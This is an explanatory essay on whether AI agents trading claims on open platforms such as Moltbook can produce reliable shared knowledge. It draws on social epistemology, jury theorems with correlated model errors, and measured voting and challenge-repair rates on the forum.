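# Can AI agents in open, high-volume exchange produce and store reliable new knowledge?

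## What would it mean for AI agents to know something together?

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to text. An AI agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. The model receives some input and writes a next step, such as a web search, some code to run or a comment to post. The surrounding software carries out that step and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Philosophers and computer scientists also use "agent" more broadly, for anything that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings, guided by its beliefs about them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this broader sense. The narrower sense is convenient because it leaves open whether a language model believes anything, which philosophers disagree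 about.

Until 2026 most agents worked alone or in small teams with a single owner. In a fixed team, the owner picks the models, gives each a role (one writes code, another looks for bugs), sets the common goal and can shut the team down. An open exchange is a shared platform where agents with many owners can join, read and post, and nobody assigns them roles. An agent reading a post there usually can't tell which model wrote it, what instructions that model's owner gave, or whether the same owner runs ten other accounts.

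Several kinds of platform fit this description. Moltbook, a general forum modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counts about 185,000 agents that had posted or commented there by October. Problem platforms such as EinsteinArena set problems and grade every submitted answer with a verifier, a program that returns a score or a pass or fail without judgement. Agent preprint servers and journals take whole papers, mostly on questions whose answers no program can score. Research communities such as Agent4Science are similar. According to the UChicago Data Science Institute, agents on Agent4Science share papers, write peer reviews and debate while humans configure and direct them.

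Opening a platform to everyone does not by itself bring in different points of view. Ada Fang, who leads a similar Harvard platform called ClawInstitute, said in John (2026), *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate*, that AI models can be very alike and tend to agree with each other. She also said that agents left to converse without direction produced nothing useful. So the group that knows something together nearly always includes some humans, who at least chose the questions.

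### Producing, checking, storing, using

The unit of exchange is the claim, a single statement that can be true or false, for example that swapping one amino acid for another makes a certain enzyme work faster. For an exchange to add such a claim to what anybody knows, four things have to happen:

1. Producing: an agent states a claim that nobody had.
2. Checking: something besides the author's own confidence shows whether the claim is true.
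3. Storing: the claim goes into the record, the stored body of claims that later agents read and build on.
4. Using: a later agent finds the claim and puts it to work.

A platform can do well at one of these and badly at another. For example, a forum may keep every post forever but check none of them, or a verifier may approve an excellent answer that no agent ever looks up again.

A claim is new if, on the day the agent posted it, neither the published literature nor the record contained it or anything that plainly implied it. If the claim is a best-known number, it can be compared with the best published number. Otherwise somebody has to search for earlier versions, and finding none is fairly weak evidence, because a model trained on much of what has been written can restate an obscure paper without any outward sign. The right comparison also depends on how the claim is tested. In ClawInstitute's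 first experiments, agents proposed mutations to improve a protein, and the researchers then revealed results from earlier laboratory work, round by round. This was a fair test of whether agents can search sensibly, but it could not confirm any discovery that the laboratory had not already made.

"Reliable" describes a process rather than a single claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* uses "global reliability" for how well a type of process performs across all or many of its applications. One can test this by taking a random sample of the claims the process accepted, checking them with a better method than the process used, and counting how many hold up. The difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem, is that one act of checking belongs to many types at once. "An agent reviewed this", "an agent reviewed this by rerunning the code" and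 "an agent reran the code on the author's own data" can all describe the same event, but the three types may have very different success rates. A reliability figure therefore means little without a description of how the claims were checked.

A claim counts as stored if an outsider can later retrieve it intact, along with its current status (accepted, disputed or withdrawn) and its provenance, meaning the trail back to its author, data, code and checks. A fresh agent could test this by trying to retrieve the claim three months later. Whether later agents use the record is a separate question, which researchers could test by giving the record to some agents, withholding it from others and comparing their work.

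Precision and recall measure how well a community chooses which claims to accept. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true or good, and recall is the share of true or good claims that get accepted. Suppose agents post 200 claims in a week, of which 50 are good, and the platform accepts 40, of which 30 are good. Precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Accepting all 200 claims would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 25%. Accepting only one claim that is beyond doubt would raise precision to 100% but lower recall to 2%.

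Precision depends on the share of submitted claims that are good as well as on the quality of the checks. The platform in the example passes 60% of good claims and one in fifteen bad ones. If only 5 of the next week's 200 claims are good, the same checks will pass about 3 good claims and 13 bad ones, and precision will fall to 19%. Recall is harder to measure, because someone has to find out which of the rejected claims were right.

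### What philosophers have meant by shared knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes the standard account in classical epistemology, in which a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and her belief is justified. Philosophers who wanted to explain science found this focus on individuals too narrow, and they broadened the account in different ways.

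Karl Popper went furthest, dividing reality in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968) into physical things, mental states and a "third world" of objective contents, such as theories, problems, arguments and the contents of journals and libraries. He held that scientific knowledge belongs to this third world and does not depend on anyone believing it. He supported this with two thought experiments. In the first, all machines disappear, along with everyone's knowledge of how to make and use them, but libraries and the human capacity to learn from them survive. Civilisation recovers after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, and recovery takes many millennia. People lose the same knowledge from their heads in both cases, so the books must account for the difference.

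One of Popper's examples, from a 1960s lecture, fits AI agents well. A computer prints a set of logarithm tables to 50 decimal places. Libraries shelve them, and nobody ever looks at most of the figures. Popper argues that each figure still contains objective knowledge because somebody could decipher it.

By that standard agents qualify very easily, probably too easily. Popper's third world has false theories in it as well as true ones, so a forum full of confident nonsense belongs there too. What Popper cared about was growth, for which he gave a schema:

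P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

An inquiry starts from a problem (P₁) and proposes a tentative theory (TT). Critical discussion or experiment then eliminates errors (EE), and what remains raises new problems (P₂). For agents to work this way, their record has to hold problems and criticisms as well as claims, and they have to stop relying on claims that have been refuted. Something must also do the criticising, because a record can't correct itself. *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) argues that Popper never reconciled the record's independence from people with its need for their criticism in order to grow.

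Alvin Goldman kept truth and belief central and asked which social practices lead people to true beliefs. A practice has what Goldman called veritistic value to the extent that it leaves people with true beliefs instead of false ones or no opinion. This fits the two measures above fairly well, because low precision gives readers false beliefs and low recall leaves them with no opinion where they could have had a true belief.

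Scoring a practice seems to require already knowing the truth, which would make the practice unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives two answers. Sometimes mathematics settles the matter, as with proofs that one way of pooling expert opinions makes a group more accurate than others do. At other times, better evidence turns up later. Medieval courts gave up trial by ordeal partly because later confessions and new eyewitnesses exposed many wrongful findings of guilt. This kind of audit is much easier on agent platforms than it was in medieval courts, since anyone with the stored code and data can rerun the code and count how many results hold up.

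Goldman's approach also allows comparison with the alternatives. *Toward an epistemology of Wikipedia* compares Wikipedia with the websites people would probably read if it did not exist, and credits it for its power, speed and fecundity (roughly, how many questions it answers, how fast, and for how many people). An agent record could likewise be worth having even if it fell short of a good journal. But the case for Wikipedia began with studies in which its reliability compared well with that of traditional encyclopedias, and an agent platform would first need similar evidence.

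Helen Longino looked at what goes on between the members of a community. Data never settle a theory by themselves, Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, argues, because background assumptions decide what the data are evidence for. Correlations, for instance, support a causal hypothesis only given further assumptions. Criticism from people with other points of view is what keeps those assumptions from being merely personal, and Longino gives four conditions for it to work:

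- The community has publicly recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
- Criticism has uptake, so that the community's beliefs change over time in response to it.
- There are public standards that critics can appeal to, themselves open to criticism.
- Intellectual authority is equal enough that consensus comes from argument and not from power or from shutting people out.

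The last condition allows some participants to have less say than others on some questions. According to the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), a participant can lose equal standing by failing to engage with criticism or respond to it.

An open exchange meets Longino's condition about forums from the start. Uptake is harder, though one can measure it by checking whether claims change after another agent objects. Equal authority is hard to maintain when accounts are cheap, since an owner who pays for a thousand agents is using the kind of economic power Longino wanted to exclude. The most serious problem is shared assumptions. Longino warns that interaction must not simply spread one participant's outlook to all the others, and that no assumption should prevail because it is too common to be noticed. A thousand agents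 built on one model could argue at length without questioning an assumption they all inherit from it.

A platform with a good verifier and no discussion might score very well by Goldman's measure while failing most of Longino's conditions. Longino could fairly reply that somebody chose what the verifier scores, and that this choice involves assumptions. Those assumptions matter a great deal for a program that predicts how well a protein will work, though they hardly matter for a bound in pure mathematics.

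### Text without a knower

One objection to all of this is that knowledge requires a knower who believes something. If language models, like databases, believe nothing, then an agent platform only turns text into more text, and there is no knowledge until a human reads some of it and has good reason to accept it. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers deny that AI systems have justified beliefs of the human sort. Philosophers also disagree about whether AI systems can give testimony. According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, some hold that a statement counts as testimony only if the speaker bears responsibility for it, which excludes sentences produced by an AI, while others would extend the theory of testimony to include them.

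Marchal and colleagues answer by defining an epistemic AI agent by what it does. Such an agent pursues epistemic goals without sustained human input and actively shapes its information environment. On justification, they side with the reliabilists, who hold that a system's outputs can be justified if the system reliably tracks the truth, whether or not it understands anything. This gives researchers something to measure, but it is unlikely to persuade the objector, who can point out that a thermometer is also reliable and few people would say it knows the temperature.

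The objection holds even if each agent has beliefs, because the record might contain a claim that no member believes. Human science has cases close to this. John Hardwig pointed out in 1985 that no single participant in a large physics experiment fully understands the evidence for the result. Hardwig was reluctant to say that the group knows the result, but the philosopher Alexander Bird is not. Bird's *When is There a Group that Knows?* discusses whether growing scientific knowledge can be a state of some social entity.

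Povich's *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* retells two of Bird's examples. Dr. Q. makes a discovery, tucks the results away and dies. Dr. N. publishes a discovery in a reputable journal and dies, and then everybody forgets the paper. No living person knows either result, but Bird says the scientific community knows Dr. N.'s and not Dr. Q.'s, because publication made it accessible.

Jennifer Lackey disagrees. If a friend's confession to a crime lies in an unopened letter on my desk, I am in a position to know about the crime, but I don't know about it. Lackey says the community is likewise in a position to know the result in Dr. N.'s paper, but doesn't know it. She adds that knowing something ought to make it rational to act on it, and a community whose members have all forgotten the result could act correctly on it only by luck.

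Povich replies that the better comparison is with memory. A person knows many things she isn't currently thinking about, and the published literature is the community's memory. As for action, Povich imagines an automated system that screens old papers for statistical quality and passes the good ones to a second system, which uses Dr. N.'s result to recommend developing a drug. A human clicks "approve" without having heard of the result. The publication thus contributed to the decision, with little luck involved. This closely resembles how agents work from a shared record.

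On Bird's view, a group must still meet demanding conditions to know something. Pharr (2025), in *Are Philosophers Functionally Integrated Enough to Socially Know?*, lists four: the members must depend on one another through a division of labour, the group must produce statements, its mechanisms for filtering out falsehoods must be reliable enough, and its outputs must be usable as inputs to further thought or action. Semiconductor physicists meet these conditions. Pharr doubts that specialist communities in analytic philosophy do, partly because their members mostly write single-author papers in parallel, whereas the physicists' separate tasks feed into joint results. An agent forum where every account posts its own essay would have the same problem. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, also hold that a group can know what no member knows,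 and that this depends on whether its epistemic structure is functioning properly.

Neither side has a decisive argument. Povich objects that the letter comparison assumes what Lackey needs to prove, and one could say much the same of the memory comparison. But people search their memories before they do something important and usually recall the relevant ones, while nobody consults unopened letters. We can therefore find out which of the two a community of agents' record resembles by observing whether agents look things up before they act and whether they find what is there.

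## Why might many agents be more reliable than one?

When no verifier can score a claim, many of the thousands of agents in an exchange can still vote on whether it is true. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote can be far more reliable than any single voter. His proof assumes that each voter is right more often than wrong and that the voters' errors are independent. Language models often meet the first condition, but their errors are rarely independent.

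### The jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of agents vote on whether a claim is true. Each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Their votes are independent, so an agent is no more or less likely to be right when another is right. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group and approaches 1 (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

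The probability that the majority is right increases because each pair of agents added to the group is more likely to correct a wrong result than to overturn a right one. The pair can change the result only if the existing majority is ahead by a single vote and both new agents vote against it. In such a close vote the other votes cancel out, so the side that is ahead is right with probability p. The pair then turns a right result into a wrong one with probability p(1 − p)², and a wrong result into a right one with probability (1 − p)p², which is larger whenever p is above one half. The probability that the majority is right approaches 1 because, by the law of large numbers, the share of agents who vote correctly settles near p as the group grows, and p is more than half.

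For example, suppose each agent is right 60% of the time. In a group of three, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A group of 101 casts about 61 correct votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer votes are correct, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so it is right about 98% of the time.

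By the same argument, adding agents makes the majority less reliable if each agent is right less than half the time. If each agent is right 40% of the time on some question, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time, and the platform would do better to ask one agent.

### Adding correlation

Keeping agents from seeing each other's votes doesn't make the votes independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who never communicate may still share evidence, concepts and methods, and one lying witness can mislead a whole jury. Agents tend to share even more. Johnson (2026) points out in *Deliberative Curation* that agents built on the same model are correlated draws from one distribution. Agents built on different models may still have learned from much the same text, and may find the same web page when they search. On a forum, they also read earlier replies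 before answering, which can start a cascade.

Let r be the correlation between one agent being right and another being right. It is 0 for independent agents and 1 for agents that always succeed and fail together. Among n independent agents, the share who vote correctly has variance p(1 − p)/n. If every pair has correlation r, this variance grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, because each agent's errors now move with those of the n − 1 others. The votes then vary as much as those of a smaller independent group, whose size is called the effective number of votes:

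n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 agents and r = 0.2, the result is 1,000/200.8, or about 5. For a million agents it is also about 5, because the formula never exceeds 1/r.

How correlation affects the majority vote depends on where the correlation comes from. A common assumption is that questions differ in difficulty. Each question has its own probability p, and every agent independently has that chance of answering it correctly. If p follows a beta distribution across questions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the number of correct votes follows a beta-binomial distribution. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) uses this model for panels of language models. The beta distribution's two parameters are ak and (1 − a)k, where a is the average accuracy, r is the correlation between votes, and k = 1/r − 1. With a = 60% and r = 0.2, k is 4 and the distribution is Beta(2.4, 1.6).

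| Agents voting | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 63% |
| 5 | 68% | 64% |
| 101 | 98% | 67% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 67% |

The right-hand column stops rising because a very large group gets a question right if p for that question is above one half, and wrong if it is below. Under Beta(2.4, 1.6), p is above one half for 67% of questions. On the other 33%, most agents favour the wrong answer, so adding voters makes a wrong result more likely.

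The 67% figure depends on this picture of difficulty as well as on r. Suppose instead that all the agents copy one source on a random fifth of questions and vote independently on the rest, and that the source is right 60% of the time. Each agent is still right 60% of the time and r is still 0.2, but the majority vote of a large group is now right on 92% of questions, because it is right on nearly all of the independent ones and 60% of the others. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the related result that, in groups of three or more, pairwise correlations can't determine how often every member fails at once. So the effective number is a useful warning, but a platform's operators mainly need to know how many questions mislead most of its agents.

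Philosophers have described the same difficulty. We can restore independence by considering only questions where the circumstances are the same, including any misleading evidence. But in some of those circumstances voters will be wrong more than half the time, so the competence condition fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. It rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible but defends the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable, assuming that voters' accuracy is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. The correlated agents in the table satisfy this assumption, and their majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, though by only seven points.

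### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers usually measure shared mistakes by giving many models the same questions and comparing their answers with an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this with two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, where random choices would match a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. Better models may therefore not solve the problem, because their errors become less independent as their accuracy improves.

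Errors appear to be more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3, a range the paper takes from earlier work. By the formula above, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

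*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, a simple form of reputation, hardly helped.

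The test counted the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements. This standard also biases Kohli's human comparison in favor of humans, because people as a group could not be wrong. Ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across three such datasets. The finding about models doesn't depend on this standard, since the same nine models were worth 2.0 effective votes on a separate task with fixed answers.

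An obvious remedy is to pick models from different companies. In Kohli's panel this achieved little, and the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real drop in correlation may not matter much. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

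p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.36, both will accept 2.9%. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this only to 2.2%, while halving both error rates with r still at 0.36 reduces it to 1.4%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two values of r within and across model families, using 15 open models and simple classifiers that read a true-or-false judgement from each model's internal activity. Both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Choosing a more accurate checker therefore seems likely to help more than choosing one from a different family.

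Voting also can't help with questions that every model gets wrong, because it can only select an answer that some model gave. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, about two and a half times as many as their pairwise correlations would predict. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere between 3% and 8%.

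Most of these experiments gave a model a question and no tools. An agent can search, run code and look at data, so its mistakes may depend less on what the underlying model learned in training, but more on what it finds in the first search result. The measurements above don't show which effect is larger.

### Agreement as a substitute for a verifier

For a few years, researchers have hoped that agreement between models could replace an answer key. In *Collective Reasoning Among LLMs*, Mousavi Davoudi, Shafiee Fard and Amiri-Margavi (2025) had one model write advanced probability questions and three others answer them. They counted the majority answer as reliable if it matched the answer of the model that wrote the question. Both the majority vote and the match measure agreement, so an answer based on a misconception shared by all four models would get a perfect score.

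Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea against known answers in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert subjects and future events, and collected 25 answers from each model, or 125 votes per question. None of the five ways they tried to combine the votes, including weighting by stated confidence, consistently beat a single answer. On the forecasting questions, every method did about as well as guessing.

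Their results for individual models fit the jury theorem fairly well, though with at most 100 questions per set the differences could be due to chance. On factual questions, one model was right 74% of the time, and voting among its own answers raised this to 80%. On 35 expert questions, another model was right 12% of the time, well below half, and voting lowered this to 9%. The expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which had screened out questions that leading models could answer, so these results overstate how often models are misled. But the questions resemble the claims that most need checking, which sound wrong but are true, or sound right but are false.

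Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet some pairs of models made correlated choices, with a coefficient of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain this, so some of the similarity must come from how developers build and train the models.

A model giving the same answer repeatedly is also weak evidence that the answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which students asked OpenAI models the same questions 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and it was wrong in 48% of those cases. Agreement was weakly associated with correctness for every model and test.

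Different models voting together can also do worse than the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. Chen compared all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models and found that a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones. This comparison is slightly unfair to voting, since identifying the best model requires an answer key. Without one, it might be enough for a platform's vote to beat its average agent.

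The best evidence that several models can be more reliable than one comes from Liu. Four models from different families solved each problem separately, and their most common answer was used to choose among 12 solutions that one of them had written. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this method picked a right solution for all 17 problems that had one among the 12. A majority vote among the 12 solutions was right on 11 problems. On graduate science questions the gain was much smaller, from 33% to 36%, although a right answer was available for 53% of the questions.

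Liu's explanation is that models rarely make the same mistake in competition mathematics. The answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so models that get it wrong usually give different answers, and a number that several of them reach is probably right. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer in that competition. They did so on 3% of the science questions, which have four options, and on 14% of a set of general questions with up to ten options. A longer list of options evidently doesn't prevent shared mistakes if one of the wrong options is attractive.

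The beta-binomial model shows how much it helps when wrong models give different answers. With 60% accuracy and r = 0.2, four models are all wrong on about 8% of questions, compared with under 3% if they were independent. If each wrong model has a 50% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, all four give that answer on only about 0.5% of questions. If the questions have just two possible answers, wrong models must agree, so all four give the same wrong answer on about 8% of questions.

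This matters for an exchange because a vote on whether to accept a claim has only two possible answers, so agents that vote a posted value true or false lose the protection they get when wrong answers scatter. Where a claim states a number or another specific result, a platform could ask agents to work it out themselves before they see it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say that pooling answers works in mathematics only because verifiers can filter them, but Liu's panel did well without a verifier. Scatter seems the better explanation, and it suggests that agreement deserves trust on questions with many possible answers and no popular misconception.

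One result on predictions is also encouraging. In an experiment cited in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, though the experiment covered 31 questions, too few to reveal a modest difference. This result is compatible with the models sharing errors, because a group with a small effective size can still perform well if its members are accurate.

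### Does diversity beat ability?

Besides cancelling each other's errors, different agents may be useful because they look in different places. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made this argument in 2004 with a simulation. They placed 2,000 points on a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher had three step sizes between 1 and 12 (for example 1, 5 and 11), moved forward whenever one of its steps led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. In a group, each member started where the last one stopped, until no member could find a higher value.

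Ten searchers picked at random ended up about two points higher than the ten that did best alone. The top ten mostly used similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes that no searcher always finds the best point and that, from any other point, some searcher in the pool can find a better one. Under these and some technical conditions, if the pool is large enough, a large enough random group from it will outperform an equally large group of its best searchers.

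The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial. Its assumptions practically guarantee that the random group reaches the best point, while the group of top performers amounts to many copies of one searcher that sometimes fails. She also argued that the simulation showed the value of randomness, not diversity. In 2019, Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues pointed out that the values on the ring are random, so doing well on one ring barely predicts doing well on the next, and the top performers aren't really experts. On smoother landscapes, where skill carries over from one problem to another, groups of the best performers often won.

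The most important assumption for agents is that every searcher sees the true value of its current point, which means the relay has a perfect verifier. EinsteinArena and similar platforms come close to this because an agent can take over another agent's best answer and learn at once whether a change improved it. On a forum where nobody can tell which of two answers is better, a diverse group has no way to keep its improvements.

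The agents must also search in different ways, and giving them different names or making their output more random may not be enough. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised a model's randomness setting from 0.7 to 1.0, its most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. Chen found some benefit from mixing models of similar quality. Three different models beat three attempts by the single best model by an average of 2.7 points. This modestly supports Hong and Page's general idea, but only when weaker models are excluded.

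### When less communication helps

Even agents that begin with different ideas can lose that diversity by communicating too much. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in 2007 with a model of scientists choosing between two methods. One is established and has a known success rate, and the other is new and in fact slightly better. In each round, every scientist tries whichever method currently looks better, shares the results with connected colleagues, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability.

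If every scientist hears from all the others, a run of unlucky results with the new method reaches the whole community at once. They may all then drop it, which ends the testing that could correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two neighbours, the bad results spread slowly, and someone is likely to keep testing long enough to find that the new method works. In the model, less connected communities settled on the better method more often but took longer.

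Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that full communication makes a group less reliable only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the problem is hard because there are few scientists, the experiments are small, or the methods are nearly equal. When evidence is plentiful, full communication is faster than limited communication and about as accurate. Zollman's warning would therefore mostly not apply to an exchange where thousands of agents run experiments that need few resources. It would apply, even on a very large platform, if the experiments need so many resources that only a handful of agents can run them.

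Agents that only exchange opinions don't meet Zollman's assumptions, because his scientists generate new evidence in every round. That is probably why *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), unlike Zollman's work, reports that the pattern of connections had little effect on the groups' conclusions. It studied groups of small open models discussing public factual claims, and some models confidently converged on false ones. Cutting connections can protect a minority that is still collecting data, but these groups had no such minority. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, so stronger ones might behave differently.

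When agents do run experiments, their owners can instruct a few of them to keep testing the unpopular method whatever the others report. Zollman's scientists lacked this option. Instructing an agent is also much easier than persuading a researcher to spend a career on an unpopular method.

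## What happens on a forum where nothing is checked?

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, has no verifier and no reviewers. An agent posts a claim, other agents comment or vote, and the post stays up whether or not it is true. This makes Moltbook a good test of whether exchange alone can produce reliable knowledge, because any reliability would have to come from the agents' own arguments and votes.

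The main studies of Moltbook measure how agents behave, not whether their claims are true, so the forum's precision and recall are unknown. But the studies show whether agents object to claims, whether authors answer, and whether anyone changes as a result. A discussion can't correct errors without these steps.

### How it works and who takes part

Agents join Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine. The owner installs Moltbook as a "skill", a text file of instructions. Every 30 minutes the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. It checks the feed, and it may comment or write a post in one of the topic communities, called submolts.

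Between 27 January and 6 October 2026, De Marzo and colleagues collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. About half of the comments were on fewer than 1% of the posts, which spam bots had flooded. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 around the launch and fell by more than 90%. In October the forum still received about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few tens of new agents became active each day.

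Most registered accounts have never posted or commented. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a homepage that listed more than 2.8 million agents. Only about 185,000 of them, or about 7%, have ever done either.

It is unclear how many people are behind the forum's agents. De Marzo and colleagues cite the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at the accounts on the social network X that owners had linked to their agents. They found 106,916, nearly all linked to a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. That conclusion seems too strong, because one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked ones had neither a picture nor a description.

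People also steer some agents after setting them up. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 15–20% of active posters had some human steering. The estimate is based on posting patterns and profile disclosures, so it would miss a person who took care to pass as an agent. After Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026), the German broadcaster DW reported that, according to critics, humans appeared to have written many of the posts. De Marzo and colleagues agree that nobody can fully verify the agents' autonomy, but they argue that the volume is too great for people to be directing most interactions. That is probably right for the totals, but it is weaker evidence that any particular famous post was written without human direction.

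### Votes

Voting is the nearest thing Moltbook has to a check, but readers can hardly learn from the votes that a claim is wrong. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in the first 40 days, 97.3% of 6.7 million comments received no upvote, and all the comments together received 1,084 downvotes. Downvotes on posts amounted to 0.6% of upvotes, whereas on Reddit they typically make up 10–20% of votes. Downvotes stayed rare as the forum aged, making up 0.31% of the 13.5 million votes in De Marzo and colleagues' data, which run to October.

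Upvotes are not much more informative. The agent with the most karma, a reputation score that is supposed to come from votes, had 235,000 points and only four posts. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the best predictor of a post's score was how closely it resembled the average post in its community. They estimated that a perfect match would score only about 30% higher than a post with no resemblance to the average. This may only mean that agents ignore off-topic posts.

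### What happens when one agent challenges another

Agents can also object in words. In *Do Agents Repair When Challenged — or Just Reply?* (2026), Zhang, Chu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Santa Cruz, studied what happens after such objections. They paired five Moltbook communities with five on Reddit. The philosophy and todayilearned communities had the same names on both sites. The other pairs were Moltbook's ponderings with Reddit's Showerthoughts, builds with buildapc, and ai with science, the loosest match.

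To qualify, a Moltbook community needed at least 750 nested replies (comments that answer another comment, not the original post), and its five most active users had to have written less than half of them. The second rule excluded Moltbook's technology community, where five accounts had written 78.5% of the nested replies. The Reddit comments dated from 2018 to 2021, before language models wrote much of what appears there.

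A program then searched the comments for stock phrases. It counted a nested reply as a challenge if the reply contained a phrase such as "source?", "that's wrong" or "disagree". It counted the challenged author's direct reply as a repair if it contained a phrase such as "to clarify", "I meant" or "fair point". A looser version counted repairs the author made anywhere in the thread within 24 hours.

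| Average of five communities | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that are nested replies | 6.4% | 66.3% |
| Challenges after which the challenged author returned | 1.2% | 40.9% |
| Challenges that led to an exchange of several turns | 0.09% | 38.5% |
| Challenges with a direct repair | 0% | 2.6% |
| Challenges with a repair in the thread within 24 hours | 0.5% | 9.4% |

The program found no direct repairs after 1,006 challenges on Moltbook. At Reddit's rate, there would have been about 26. The true rate on Moltbook is probably below 0.3%, because an event that never happens in n tries probably has a rate below 3/n. The paper's appendices differ slightly from these figures. One lists 769 challenges for the same communities, and another gives a repair rate of 0.3%, or about three cases, so it is safer to say that almost no challenges led to direct repairs than that none did.

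The program looks for stock phrases, so it misses many repairs. Zhang and colleagues had people label 265 exchanges and compared the labels with the program's output. The program detected repairs with 91% precision but only 48% recall, mostly missing authors who clarified or added evidence without a stock phrase. If it misses the same share of repairs on Reddit, dividing both 24-hour rates by 0.48 gives about 1% for Moltbook and about 20% for Reddit, which is still a large gap.

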